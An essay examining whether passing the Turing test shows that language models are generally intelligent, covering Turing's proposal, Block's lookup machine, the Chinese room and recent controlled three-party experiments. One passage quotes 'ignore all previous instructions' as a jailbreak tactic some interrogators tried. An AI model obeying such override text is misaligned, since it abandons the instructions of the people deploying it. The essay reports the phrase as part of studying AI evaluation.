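# Whether Passing the Turing Test Shows That Language Models Are Generally Intelligent

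## The test, the claim and the objection

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950. In 2025 Jones and Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that judges who talked to a person and to the language model GPT-4.5 at the same time picked the model as the human in 73% of cases. In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors, including Belkin, went further. They argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature, that current language models are generally intelligent. Critics reply that nobody calls a pocket calculator a mind, even though it beats people at arithmetic.

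### Turing's game

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but within a paragraph replaces it with a game. Answering the question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions had to follow ordinary usage, the answer would come from something like a Gallup poll, which Turing thought absurd.

The game is first played by three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and probably does best by telling the truth, though this helps her little, since the man can also claim to be the woman. Answers are typed so that the interrogator can't judge by voice. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often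 as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the contest is between a machine and a human being. Researchers now call this form the three-party test, in which an interrogator questions two "witnesses" (Turing's word), one human and one machine, and must say which is the human.

Turing liked the typed format because it separates intellectual capacities from physical ones. A machine should not be penalised for failing in a beauty competition, nor a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Questions can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. The witness declines the sonnet and finds the checkmate. It takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764, and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but it may be deliberate,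 since he later writes that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose so that perfect arithmetic didn't reveal it to be a machine. So even in the original proposal, a machine can do well at the game while doing a task badly.

Turing also conceded that the game is weighted against the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. A machine might fail because its way of thinking, though it should count as thinking, is very different from a human's. Turing called this objection very strong and replied only that it need not worry anyone if a machine does play the game well. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a machine cannot think, so any argument from the test has to rest on a pass.

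Turing predicted in the paper that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning, so the machine would fool the interrogator in at least 30% of games. He never called this a pass mark. In a three-party game a random guess is right half the time, so a machine could fulfil the prediction while interrogators still identified it at a rate well above chance.

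Turing never wrote that a machine that passes his test is generally intelligent; later readers added that inference. In his 1950 paper, he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and predicted only that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport points out that, outside its title, the paper uses the words "intelligence" and "intelligent" just twice. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), Rapaport argues that Turing would say only that a language model passes the test.

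### Language models, narrow systems and AGI

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends more on a vast set of adjustable numbers than on hand-written rules. Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To generate text, the network computes how likely each possible token is to come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Rapaport passes on the term "super-autocomplete" as a first approximation. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, and build it into a product such as ChatGPT. Most writers use one name for the model and the product, though they are different things. The prediction task is the same for a recipe as for a proof, which is part of why people can ask a single model about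 both.

A narrow system performs one kind of task, however well. The standard example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel notes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that a person typically has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system to make it work properly again if its context or task specification changes even a little. Turing described a similar impression in 1950, writing that people see thousands of machines, each useless for a slightly different purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. He thought the conclusion hasty, because many of the limits came from small memories, and because a digital computer with enough storage and the right program can imitate any other.

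According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), the founders of the field set out to build machines with the general cognitive ability that people have, and the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy coined in 1955, referred to such machines. Building them proved very hard, and researchers gradually turned to solving one type of problem at a time, with much of the intelligence coming from the programmer.

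The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) dates from 1997, when the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, from managing a mine to planning a battle. The phrase spread through Goertzel, Shane Legg (later a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind) and Peter Voss, who arrived at it independently of Gubrud in 2002 as the title for a book published in 2005. A conference series followed, and people in the field noticed only afterwards that Gubrud had used the phrase first.

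Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) explains that the term AGI stuck because it moved attention away from AI as parlour-game imitation and towards competence across many domains. If that is right, AGI came to mean breadth partly because people had grown dissatisfied with imitation as a goal, yet people now cite success at imitation as evidence for AGI.

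There is no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) samples several, including OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to at least $100 billion in profits. The first sets a standard that no individual person meets, and profit is a poor guide to what a system can do.

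A more useful definition for judging the claim is that general intelligence is adequate competence across a broad range of tasks, including tasks for which nobody prepared the system. AGI is then a machine with general intelligence, usually measured against a human adult. Chen and colleagues use a similar standard. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.

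### The two inferences

People reach the conclusion that models are generally intelligent by two routes. One starts from the test:

1. The model passes a Turing test.
2. Whatever passes a Turing test is generally intelligent.
3. Therefore the model is generally intelligent.

The other starts from performance:

1. The model beats people at many tasks.
2. Whatever beats people at many tasks is generally intelligent.
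3. Therefore the model is generally intelligent.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise in each. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the argument from the test. He argues in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the bar in the 2025 experiment was too low, since fooling many people some of the time is different from fooling a trained judge for hours. He adds that passing would not prove much anyway. Ben Bergen, a co-author of that experiment, has related doubts, and says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026) that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

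Turing's remark about the fields of human endeavour is the best support for the premise that anything that passes the test is generally intelligent. If an interrogator can raise any subject, a machine competent in only a few should fail. But this works only to the extent that interrogators cover many subjects and ask hard questions, and five minutes gives them little time to do so.

The premise about beating people rests on how we judge one another. In passages quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues observe that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do and the problems they solve, not by looking inside their heads. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they write, and they want the same rule for machines.

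That position is weaker than either numbered argument and easier to defend. It claims only that passing is some evidence of general intelligence, not that whatever passes is generally intelligent, so a counterexample to the strict version does not refute it. The disagreement is then about how much each result should raise our confidence, and whether a pass in conversation and a high score in mathematics are separate pieces of evidence or largely reflect the same training.

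### The objection

The reply to both inferences is roughly that tools beat people too, and that intelligence has many dimensions. On this view, a model that beats people is smarter than they are only along some of those dimensions, as a calculator is along one.

Both sides accept that beating people at one task is not enough for general intelligence. Michael Kates, a reader of the Daily Nous article, asked whether anyone thinks a calculator is intelligent. Another commenter answered by quoting the Nature piece, in which Chen and colleagues say that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite superhuman ability at calculation. The argument therefore depends on the word "many", but the number of tasks alone does not show general intelligence either. A spreadsheet with a thousand macros (short programs that each automate one chore) might beat an office clerk at a thousand chores,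 yet it would need a new macro for the next one.

The point about dimensions is more fundamental, because it applies to the conclusion regardless of the argument for it. Goertzel says that animal psychology has no clear way to decide whether cats or dogs are smarter. The phrase "human-level" is awkward for the same reason, since ordinary software has long been far better than people at multiplying large numbers. Goertzel prefers "human-capable", which describes a system at least as good as people on every major dimension of human intelligence. A model that falls far short on one of those dimensions doesn't meet that standard, however well it does on the others.

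But a mind can be "smarter only along some dimensions" and still be "generally intelligent". The first phrase compares two minds, and the second means that one mind is good enough over a wide enough range. A person who is worse than the neighbours at chess and mental arithmetic still has general intelligence. No individual can do every cognitive task, so Chen and colleagues do not require it of a machine. Someone could accept the whole objection and still think that AGI has arrived. To defeat the claim, the objector has to show something more specific, for instance that a model's weak areas fall below any reasonable standard of adequacy, or that it fails on tasks unlike those in its training.

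### Intelligent, general, conscious

Much of the argument over these claims conflates whether a model is intelligent, whether it is general and whether it is conscious. Intelligence here means how well a system handles the problems it meets, and generality means how wide a range of problems it can handle. A chess program may be brilliant at a tiny range of problems, while a young child can handle a wide range, most of it with modest skill.

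A wide range of tasks is different from an open-ended one. Goertzel judged the models of 2023 to be "closed-scope" systems, which covered more kinds of task than any one person does, but only kinds that already had examples on the internet. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his verdict is dated. The distinction still applies, though, and counting the tasks a model can do would not show whether its range is open-ended.

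Only intelligence and generality are at issue here, not consciousness, which is whether a system feels anything. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that a machine could not be called the equal of a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this view would leave each of us unsure whether anyone else thinks. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that we must solve the mystery before asking how a machine would do in the game. Gubrud likewise wrote that AGI need not be conscious, and Rapaport leaves conscious experience out of the meaning of "intelligent". However, one definition in the 2025 sample requires consciousness for "strong AI", so neither a pass in conversation nor a high score would be enough to meet it.

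Several kinds of evidence bear on those two questions. Philosophical argument can show whether passing a conversation test could ever be enough to show general intelligence, while controlled Turing tests can show that a particular model passes with particular interrogators and a set time limit. Calculators and chess programs show how much follows from beating people at one task, and the logic of comparing minds on many dimensions shows when "smarter" has a definite meaning. Statistics across benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems used to score models, can show whether abilities rise and fall together, and profiles of a model's separate abilities can show where the gaps are. Records of models in use can show whether they stay competent on work that nobody prepared them for.

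## What passing a conversation test could show in principle

Some philosophers think no conversation, however long, could show that a machine is intelligent. Others think a hard enough conversation would give us the same reason to believe a machine has a mind as we have to believe other people do.

### Why behaviour might be enough

We credit other people with minds because of how they behave. Turing called this the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Anyone who applies this convention to people but not to a machine that talks just as well needs a reason for the difference. The fact that it's a machine is a reason only if there is a separate argument that machines can't think.

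Turing modelled his test on the oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his imagined example, a candidate has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A recording of someone reading a sonnet could not answer such questions. Turing thought that even Jefferson, who had demanded that a machine feel emotion, would not call a machine that could answer them "an easy contrivance".

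In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) traces the disagreement over the test to two pictures of intelligence. On one, intelligence is like a cold. A schoolboy can cough and stay in bed without having a cold, because a cold is the germ and not the symptoms. On the other, intelligence is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it is silly to say that he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship.

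A claim of general intelligence also needs evidence of ability across many subjects. Interrogators may raise any subject, so a machine they cannot tell from a person must match people on whatever the interrogators think to ask.

### Definition, sufficient condition or evidence

People make stronger or weaker claims about what passing the Turing test shows. If the test is a definition, being intelligent just means being able to pass, so anything intelligent must have that ability. If it is a sufficient condition, anything that passes is intelligent, but something intelligent might still fail. If it is evidence, a pass makes intelligence more likely, but later findings can make it less likely.

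The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that Turing regarded doing well at the imitation game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and therefore not as a definition. He allowed that a thinking machine might do badly at the game. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which he said that he didn't want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". In *The Turing Test*, a review of the test's first fifty years, the cognitive scientist Robert French nevertheless credits Turing with an "elegant operational definition of thinking".

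The philosopher James Moor defends the evidential reading, in which the test provides inductive evidence of intelligence. He holds that a pass would be good grounds for attributing intelligence unless later evidence overturned that conclusion, such as the discovery that a person had been controlling the machine remotely.

Saying that passing the test is "sufficient" for intelligence can mean either that nothing unintelligent could pass in any possible world, or only that nothing unintelligent will pass in the actual world.

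### Block's lookup machine

The best-known argument against the test exploits that ambiguity. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the test but, he argued, would have "the intelligence of a toaster".

Programmers could in principle list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so much in that time. The programmers would then store in a machine the conversations in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and does the same. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers could write what one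 particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would have said. The machine would have a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator might type without ever working anything out.

Block accepts that a machine built by people could be intelligent. If programmers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, as a child's is. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of for that exact conversation. Block compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant.

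The table is far too large to build. Suppose an interrogator has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, and takes eight turns. That gives 1,000^8, or 10^24, possible histories, each of which needs a reply. A team writing a billion replies a second would take about 32 million years. Sixteen turns would give 10^48 histories. Block mentions an estimate of 10^1500 for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe.

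Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to give sensible replies to anything. If that definition were right, an unintelligent thing with this ability would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Block has described one without contradiction, so the definition fails, and so does the claim that passing guarantees intelligence in every possible world.

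Evidence is different, because it concerns what could have produced a conversation that actually took place. Shieber accepts Block's logical point but calculates that no real table could last long. Even if the universe could store 10^200 bits, a deliberately generous figure, a table of that size would run out of prepared answers after about 140 words of unrestricted questioning, which is under a minute of speech. If a machine gets through a longer conversation on any subject the interrogator chooses, we can rule out a complete table. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers has only one for every trillion histories in the eight-turn example, so it can't be storing a reply to each.

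Not everyone accepts Block's argument about the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) objects that nobody would need to write the replies by hand, because if a program could model a human mind, a second program could automatically convert it into an equivalent table. McDermott thinks that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit the table with them. He may be right, but the evidential reading doesn't depend on it, since neither a handwritten table nor a generated one could exist.

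The more serious worry is that ruling out a complete table does not rule out every other shortcut, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out. Block himself suggests that, because people in a long test get bored, misread questions and ramble, a machine that only had to do as well as most people might pass with a fairly small set of stored conversations and some conversational tricks.

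Shieber gives a partial answer by treating the test as a sample. Suppose a machine replies sensibly in three quarters of 100 conversations drawn at random from all possible ones. A machine whose true rate was below half would do that well less than about once in 500 attempts. With 1,000 conversations, the figure falls to about once in 10^27. Such a result would make luck an unlikely explanation, and the test would expose a shortcut that worked for only a few subjects. But real interrogators talk about whatever occurs to them instead of sampling at random from all possible conversations, so if they mostly make small talk, a high score is evidence only of a general capacity for small talk.

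### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* makes a different objection. Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book written in English. The person receives slips of paper covered in Chinese characters, looks up the shapes, and follows the rules to pass other slips out. Chinese speakers outside find the answers as good as a native speaker's, but the person still doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what this person does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

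The usual response, known as the systems reply, is that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rules and notes, just as we say that a speaker understands English, not a single brain cell. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, do everything in their head and still understand no Chinese. Block discusses a similar objection to his own examples from the philosopher William Lycan, who suggested that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see nothing that looked like experience either. Block thinks he can construct cases that avoid this objection, but he concedes that intuitions about such cases are too easy to manipulate to settle anything on their own.

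Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, so it defeats a claim of general intelligence only if understanding is part of the definition. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's on any subject. Such a room could explain a proof, plan a journey and play a game that someone had just invented and described to it. It would then be competent across a broad range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared it for, whether or not anything in it understood Chinese.

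### Is the test too easy?

In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. He argued that thinking involves a range of abilities, and that success at the imitation game is only one example of what a thinking thing can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that repeated games would test many abilities, including arithmetic, the rules of other games and a little politics. It calls it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the imitation game and bad at everything else. This is a good reply to Gunderson, but only if interrogators do test those abilities.

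A friendly judge may require little of a program, as ELIZA shows. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it in the 1960s, and experimenters still use it as a baseline. Block describes how it looks for key words and ranks them, so a remark that contains "father" might get the response "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It also swaps "you" and "me" to turn statements into questions. When nothing matches, it returns to an earlier remark or uses a stock line. Yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block thinks it is silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its interrogators are.

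Marcus's main objection is that the Turing test measures human gullibility, not intelligence. His example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine and whose author declared victory in 2014. It changed the subject or made a joke when it couldn't answer a question, and its cover story gave judges a reason to excuse the gaps in its answers. Marcus is right that Goostman contributed nothing of lasting value to AI, but an interrogator who refuses to move on can easily catch a program that deflects hard questions. Goostman is therefore much stronger evidence against short tests with trusting judges than against the Turing test itself.

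Marcus also quotes the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing the test "is not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence". This is advice about what engineers should aim for, and it could be sound even if a pass were excellent evidence of general intelligence. But a pass is weaker evidence when people have built the machine in order to pass.

### Is it too human?

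French made nearly the opposite complaint in 1990. He argued that the test guarantees only "culturally-oriented intelligence", and that interrogators could unmask any machine that had not lived a human life. They might ask whether "Flugblogs" would be a good name for a breakfast cereal, or how well a grand piano would serve as a wheelbarrow. French thought that people answer such questions using a mass of associations absorbed from their culture, and that nobody could write these down and program them into a machine. He also proposed measuring reaction times, since people recognise a word faster after seeing a related one.

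The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may agree less than French assumed. One contributor finds "Flugly" entirely unsuitable for a teddy bear because it resembles a rude slang word. The entry adds that the typed format can hide reaction times, and that a machine able to learn might pick up the associations as children do.

Language models have made that last reply more persuasive, because people's associations show up in their writing, and developers train models on a great deal of it. French's questions are therefore probably a weaker barrier than they seemed in 1990. His underlying point still supports Turing's concession that a machine might fail the test only because it thinks differently from us.

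### Gonçalves's defence

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that most of these criticisms apply to a later version of the test rather than to Turing's own. Gonçalves blames Weizenbaum, who in 1966 described his experiment with ELIZA as a striking form of Turing's test. Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to master language, whereas Weizenbaum asked how simple a program could be and still appear intelligent. The chatbot competitions of the 1990s followed Weizenbaum.

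According to Gonçalves, Turing's test excludes any machine engineered specifically to pass it. His best evidence is a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce an intended result would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside. But Turing's 1950 paper describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate arithmetical mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with a strict ban, so Turing's position was probably less clear-cut than Gonçalves suggests.

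Gonçalves also reads the 1950 paper as a thought experiment. Turing would have been content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence, but his critics dismissed chess as rule-bound and treated language as the mark of thought. Turing adopted their standard to answer them. This explains why the paper describes several versions of the game and specifies so few of the details an experimenter would need.

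The philosopher Markus Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, takes the test seriously as an experiment but objects that it rewards impersonation, which need not have anything to do with intelligence. Gonçalves would say that deception was only a playful means to an end. That seems right as history, but the practical problem remains, because when a machine has been trained to seem human, a pass is partly evidence of that training.

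Gonçalves accepts that language models now pass the test, and he considers it a scientific discovery that a machine can master language from patterns of use alone. He asks who, before this happened, would have said that learning and using a language requires no intelligence. This is a fair challenge to anyone who discounts the test only after a machine has passed it. It gives a reason to call the models intelligent in some sense, but does not establish how broad their competence is.

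### How much a pass should change our minds

Probability makes it possible to put these objections on one scale. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 machines are generally intelligent. Each of these has a 90% chance of passing the test, and each of the other 900 has a 5% chance. We would then expect 90 generally intelligent machines and 45 others to pass. Since 90 of the 135 passes are by generally intelligent machines, a pass raises the probability that a machine is generally intelligent from 10% to 67%.

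Now suppose that a machine without general intelligence passes with probability 0.6. Then 540 of the 900 pass, general machines account for 90 of 630 passes, and the probability that a machine that passes is generally intelligent rises only to 14%. A pass is weaker evidence than before because more machines without general intelligence pass, while the general machines pass at the same rate.

Gullible judges and conversational tricks make a machine without general intelligence more likely to pass. French's objection is that a generally intelligent machine may fail because it doesn't think like a human. A test can have both faults at once, and each makes a pass weaker evidence of general intelligence. If 100 of 1,000 machines are generally intelligent, and 90% of them pass along with 5% of the others, they account for 90 of 135 passes, or about 67%. If an alien style of thought cuts their pass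 rate to 30%, they account for 30 of 75 passes, or 40%.

A language model learns to predict what people write, so its training comes close to rewarding it for sounding like a person. If a chess program that had never processed a sentence could carry on a conversation well, broad intelligence would be a serious candidate explanation. When a language model does so, its training offers an explanation that doesn't require intelligence as broad.

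The training also gives some reason to expect breadth, since predicting what people write about chemistry and contract law may require some competence in both. That supports starting with a probability higher than 10%. Passing the test still adds little evidence unless the questions distinguish competent machines from those that merely sound human.

Repeating the test doesn't fix this either. A shortcut that works in one five-minute chat will probably work in the next, so the passes are not independent evidence, and the tenth adds much less than the first. The same caution applies when Chen and colleagues treat general intelligence as the best explanation of what models do, because that judgment depends on how good the rival explanations are.

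### Longer tests and better judges

How much a pass shows depends mostly on details that the phrase "passing the Turing test" leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogator and the human witness, and the number of independent sessions. Rapaport says that there is no such thing as "the" Turing test, only various tests like it, and asks instead whether a system has consistently passed many of them with many judges. Using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms, he distinguishes "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person chats, perhaps once, with no particular wish to catch a machine, from "aggressive probing", in which an expert tries to find what the system lacks.

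Rapaport thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a model to be intelligent. This view is a sensible guide to how people will treat these systems. But it can't settle whether a model is generally intelligent, because someone who has only had friendly conversations with the model may never have asked for anything it couldn't do.

Turing wanted average interrogators, and said in 1952 that they should not be experts about machines. Gonçalves suggests two reasons. Turing thought that people who can explain a machine's behaviour are less tempted to see intelligence in it, so experts might dismiss real intelligence. A pass with ordinary judges would also mark a change in how the public saw machines. Both are good reasons if the aim is to measure public opinion. For evidence of general intelligence, skilled judges are better, because they know which questions expose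 a machine that only sounds competent. Their bias is manageable, because a judge who calls every witness a machine will misidentify the humans too.

Pantsar proposes instead to place the machine in an existing online community and see whether its members identify it as a computer after enough interactions. This allows more time than a single interview, and he adds that developers should not build the machine with the test in mind. But people who aren't looking for a machine have little reason to ask it anything difficult.

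The length of the test matters because some abilities barely show in a short conversation. In online discussions of AI, people have argued that a machine could pass a two-hour test and still need a fundamental advance to pass a hundred-hour one. This is plausible because an interrogator can sample a machine's existing abilities in two hours, but with a hundred hours they can also invent a board game, teach it to the machine on Monday and see on Friday whether its play has improved. They can set a project in which each day's work depends on the day before, or return to a mistake and check that the correction lasted. People do these things routinely, so a generally intelligent machine would still have a good chance of passing, while one that relied on familiar patterns of talk would have many more chances to fail.

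The test can't be lengthened indefinitely without ruling out humans too. Block points out that few people could pass one that lasted ninety years. But a much shorter test can still include learning. An expert who spends an afternoon teaching a machine something new will find out more about how general its intelligence is than a hundred strangers who each chat with it for five minutes.

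## Controlled Turing tests of language models

The 73% figure comes from an experiment with lay interrogators and five-minute chats. Jones and Bergen (2026) give the full account in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in PNAS in May 2026. They had released the five-minute results in March 2025 and later ran a fifteen-minute version. Other researchers have run the test with different models, languages and judges, and some got very different results.

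### The five-minute experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, in random order. The interrogator chatted with a human witness and an AI witness side by side on a split screen. Each message could have at most 300 characters. When time ran out, or earlier if they had decided, the interrogator said which witness was human, how confident they were and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

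The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data, so that they could not choose a hypothesis afterwards to fit the results. They also assigned the AI witnesses at random, so that only chance could give one system easier interrogators than another.

The AI witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s. In a basic prompt, Jones and Bergen told the language models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also contained the rules of the game and some recent news. In most of their games, GPT-4.5 and Llama got a persona prompt, which added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these two models after trying five prompts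 and seven models in an exploratory study.

The table gives each system's win rate, which is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| AI witness | Games | Win rate, all games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 247 | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 123 | 38% | 26% | 47% |
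| GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 125 | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers against every system. Jones and Bergen think this may be because the students had more in common with one another, and could ask about the latest slang or lunch spots on campus. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student in 69% of games.

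### What counts as a pass

A machine that interrogators can't tell from a person should win about half its games, but so would any machine if the interrogators guessed at random. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule out random guessing. ELIZA won only 23% of its games, significantly below chance in both groups, so most interrogators were trying and could spot a weak program.

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. A small study makes passing easier, because with few games a win rate below 50% could be due to chance. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its 76 games in the Prolific group, which was not significantly below 50%. If it had won 42% of 760 games, it would clearly have failed.

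Winning significantly more than half of the games is a stronger result, since a shortage of data can't produce it. GPT-4.5 with the persona did this in both groups. It won 185 of 254 games overall, and the chance of a fair coin landing heads at least that often in 254 flips is less than one in a billion. Llama with the persona won significantly more than half only in the Prolific group. It won 45% of its 108 games among the undergraduates, so its pass there means only that the data didn't show a failure.

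*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), which criticises an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, argues that a machine's best possible score is 50%. This is a fair point about GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because interrogators who mistake the machine for a human that often must be responding to some difference between it and the people. If they had reversed all their verdicts, they would have correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 73% of games.

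Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ from one another. If two people competed as witnesses, one might usually win because of their personality or way of writing. So a machine can beat the average person at seeming human without being any easier to recognise as a machine. This is a fair answer, but it also means that GPT-4.5 got its extra 23 points by coming closer than the actual people did to what interrogators expected a person to be like, not by being more intelligent.

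### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen then ran a preregistered replication with 205 Prolific workers and 396 games. Nobody could end a game early, so each lasted fifteen minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

Both models passed again. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, only marginally above chance, and Llama with the persona won 56%, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. ELIZA won 17% of its games.

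The extra time seems to have helped interrogators identify ELIZA, whose win rate among Prolific workers had been 27% in the shorter games. Llama's win rate also fell, from 65% to 56%, but a drop of that size could be chance in samples of about 140 and 150 games. In the five-minute study, interrogators were somewhat more accurate against Llama in longer games. More time may therefore help a little against language models too, but these interrogators did no better than guessing even with fifteen minutes.

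### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined questions about chess, sums and sonnets. In 61% of the five-minute games the interrogator made small talk, asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and in 19% they simply asked whether the witness was human. (A game could fall into several categories.)

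Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models learn from so much writing about these topics. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model ignore its prompt. Few people tried either. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tactics helped or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

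Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. But their verdicts were among the most accurate when they decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something. One wrote that the witness lacked knowledge "that any AI should know". Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

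So a model could lose a game by answering a hard question well. In UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen says the models won partly by making human-like mistakes. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness rather than measuring intelligence directly. They argue that in 1950, a lack of intelligence was the most obvious thing that would give a machine away. Computers have since become good at logic and arithmetic, so people now look for humanity mostly in social behaviour.

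This is probably right about why some current models do better on the test than others, but it doesn't show that the test requires no intelligence. A model that was judged human 73% of the time had to reply convincingly to whatever strangers typed, including jokes and nonsense, which ELIZA usually couldn't do.

### The dispute over the persona prompt

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without the persona and 73% with it. A critic can therefore credit the researchers' instructions for the pass and argue that the model only followed them.

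Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions of some kind. People wrote ELIZA's rules too, and without any prompt a language model would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no persona prompt. These are good reasons to say that the system as a whole passed, and instructions to use slang only help a program that can already hold a conversation.

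The persona resembles the cover story of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy, which helped excuse its bad answers. GPT-4.5, by contrast, could already answer the questions, and seems to have needed its persona because it otherwise sounded like an assistant.

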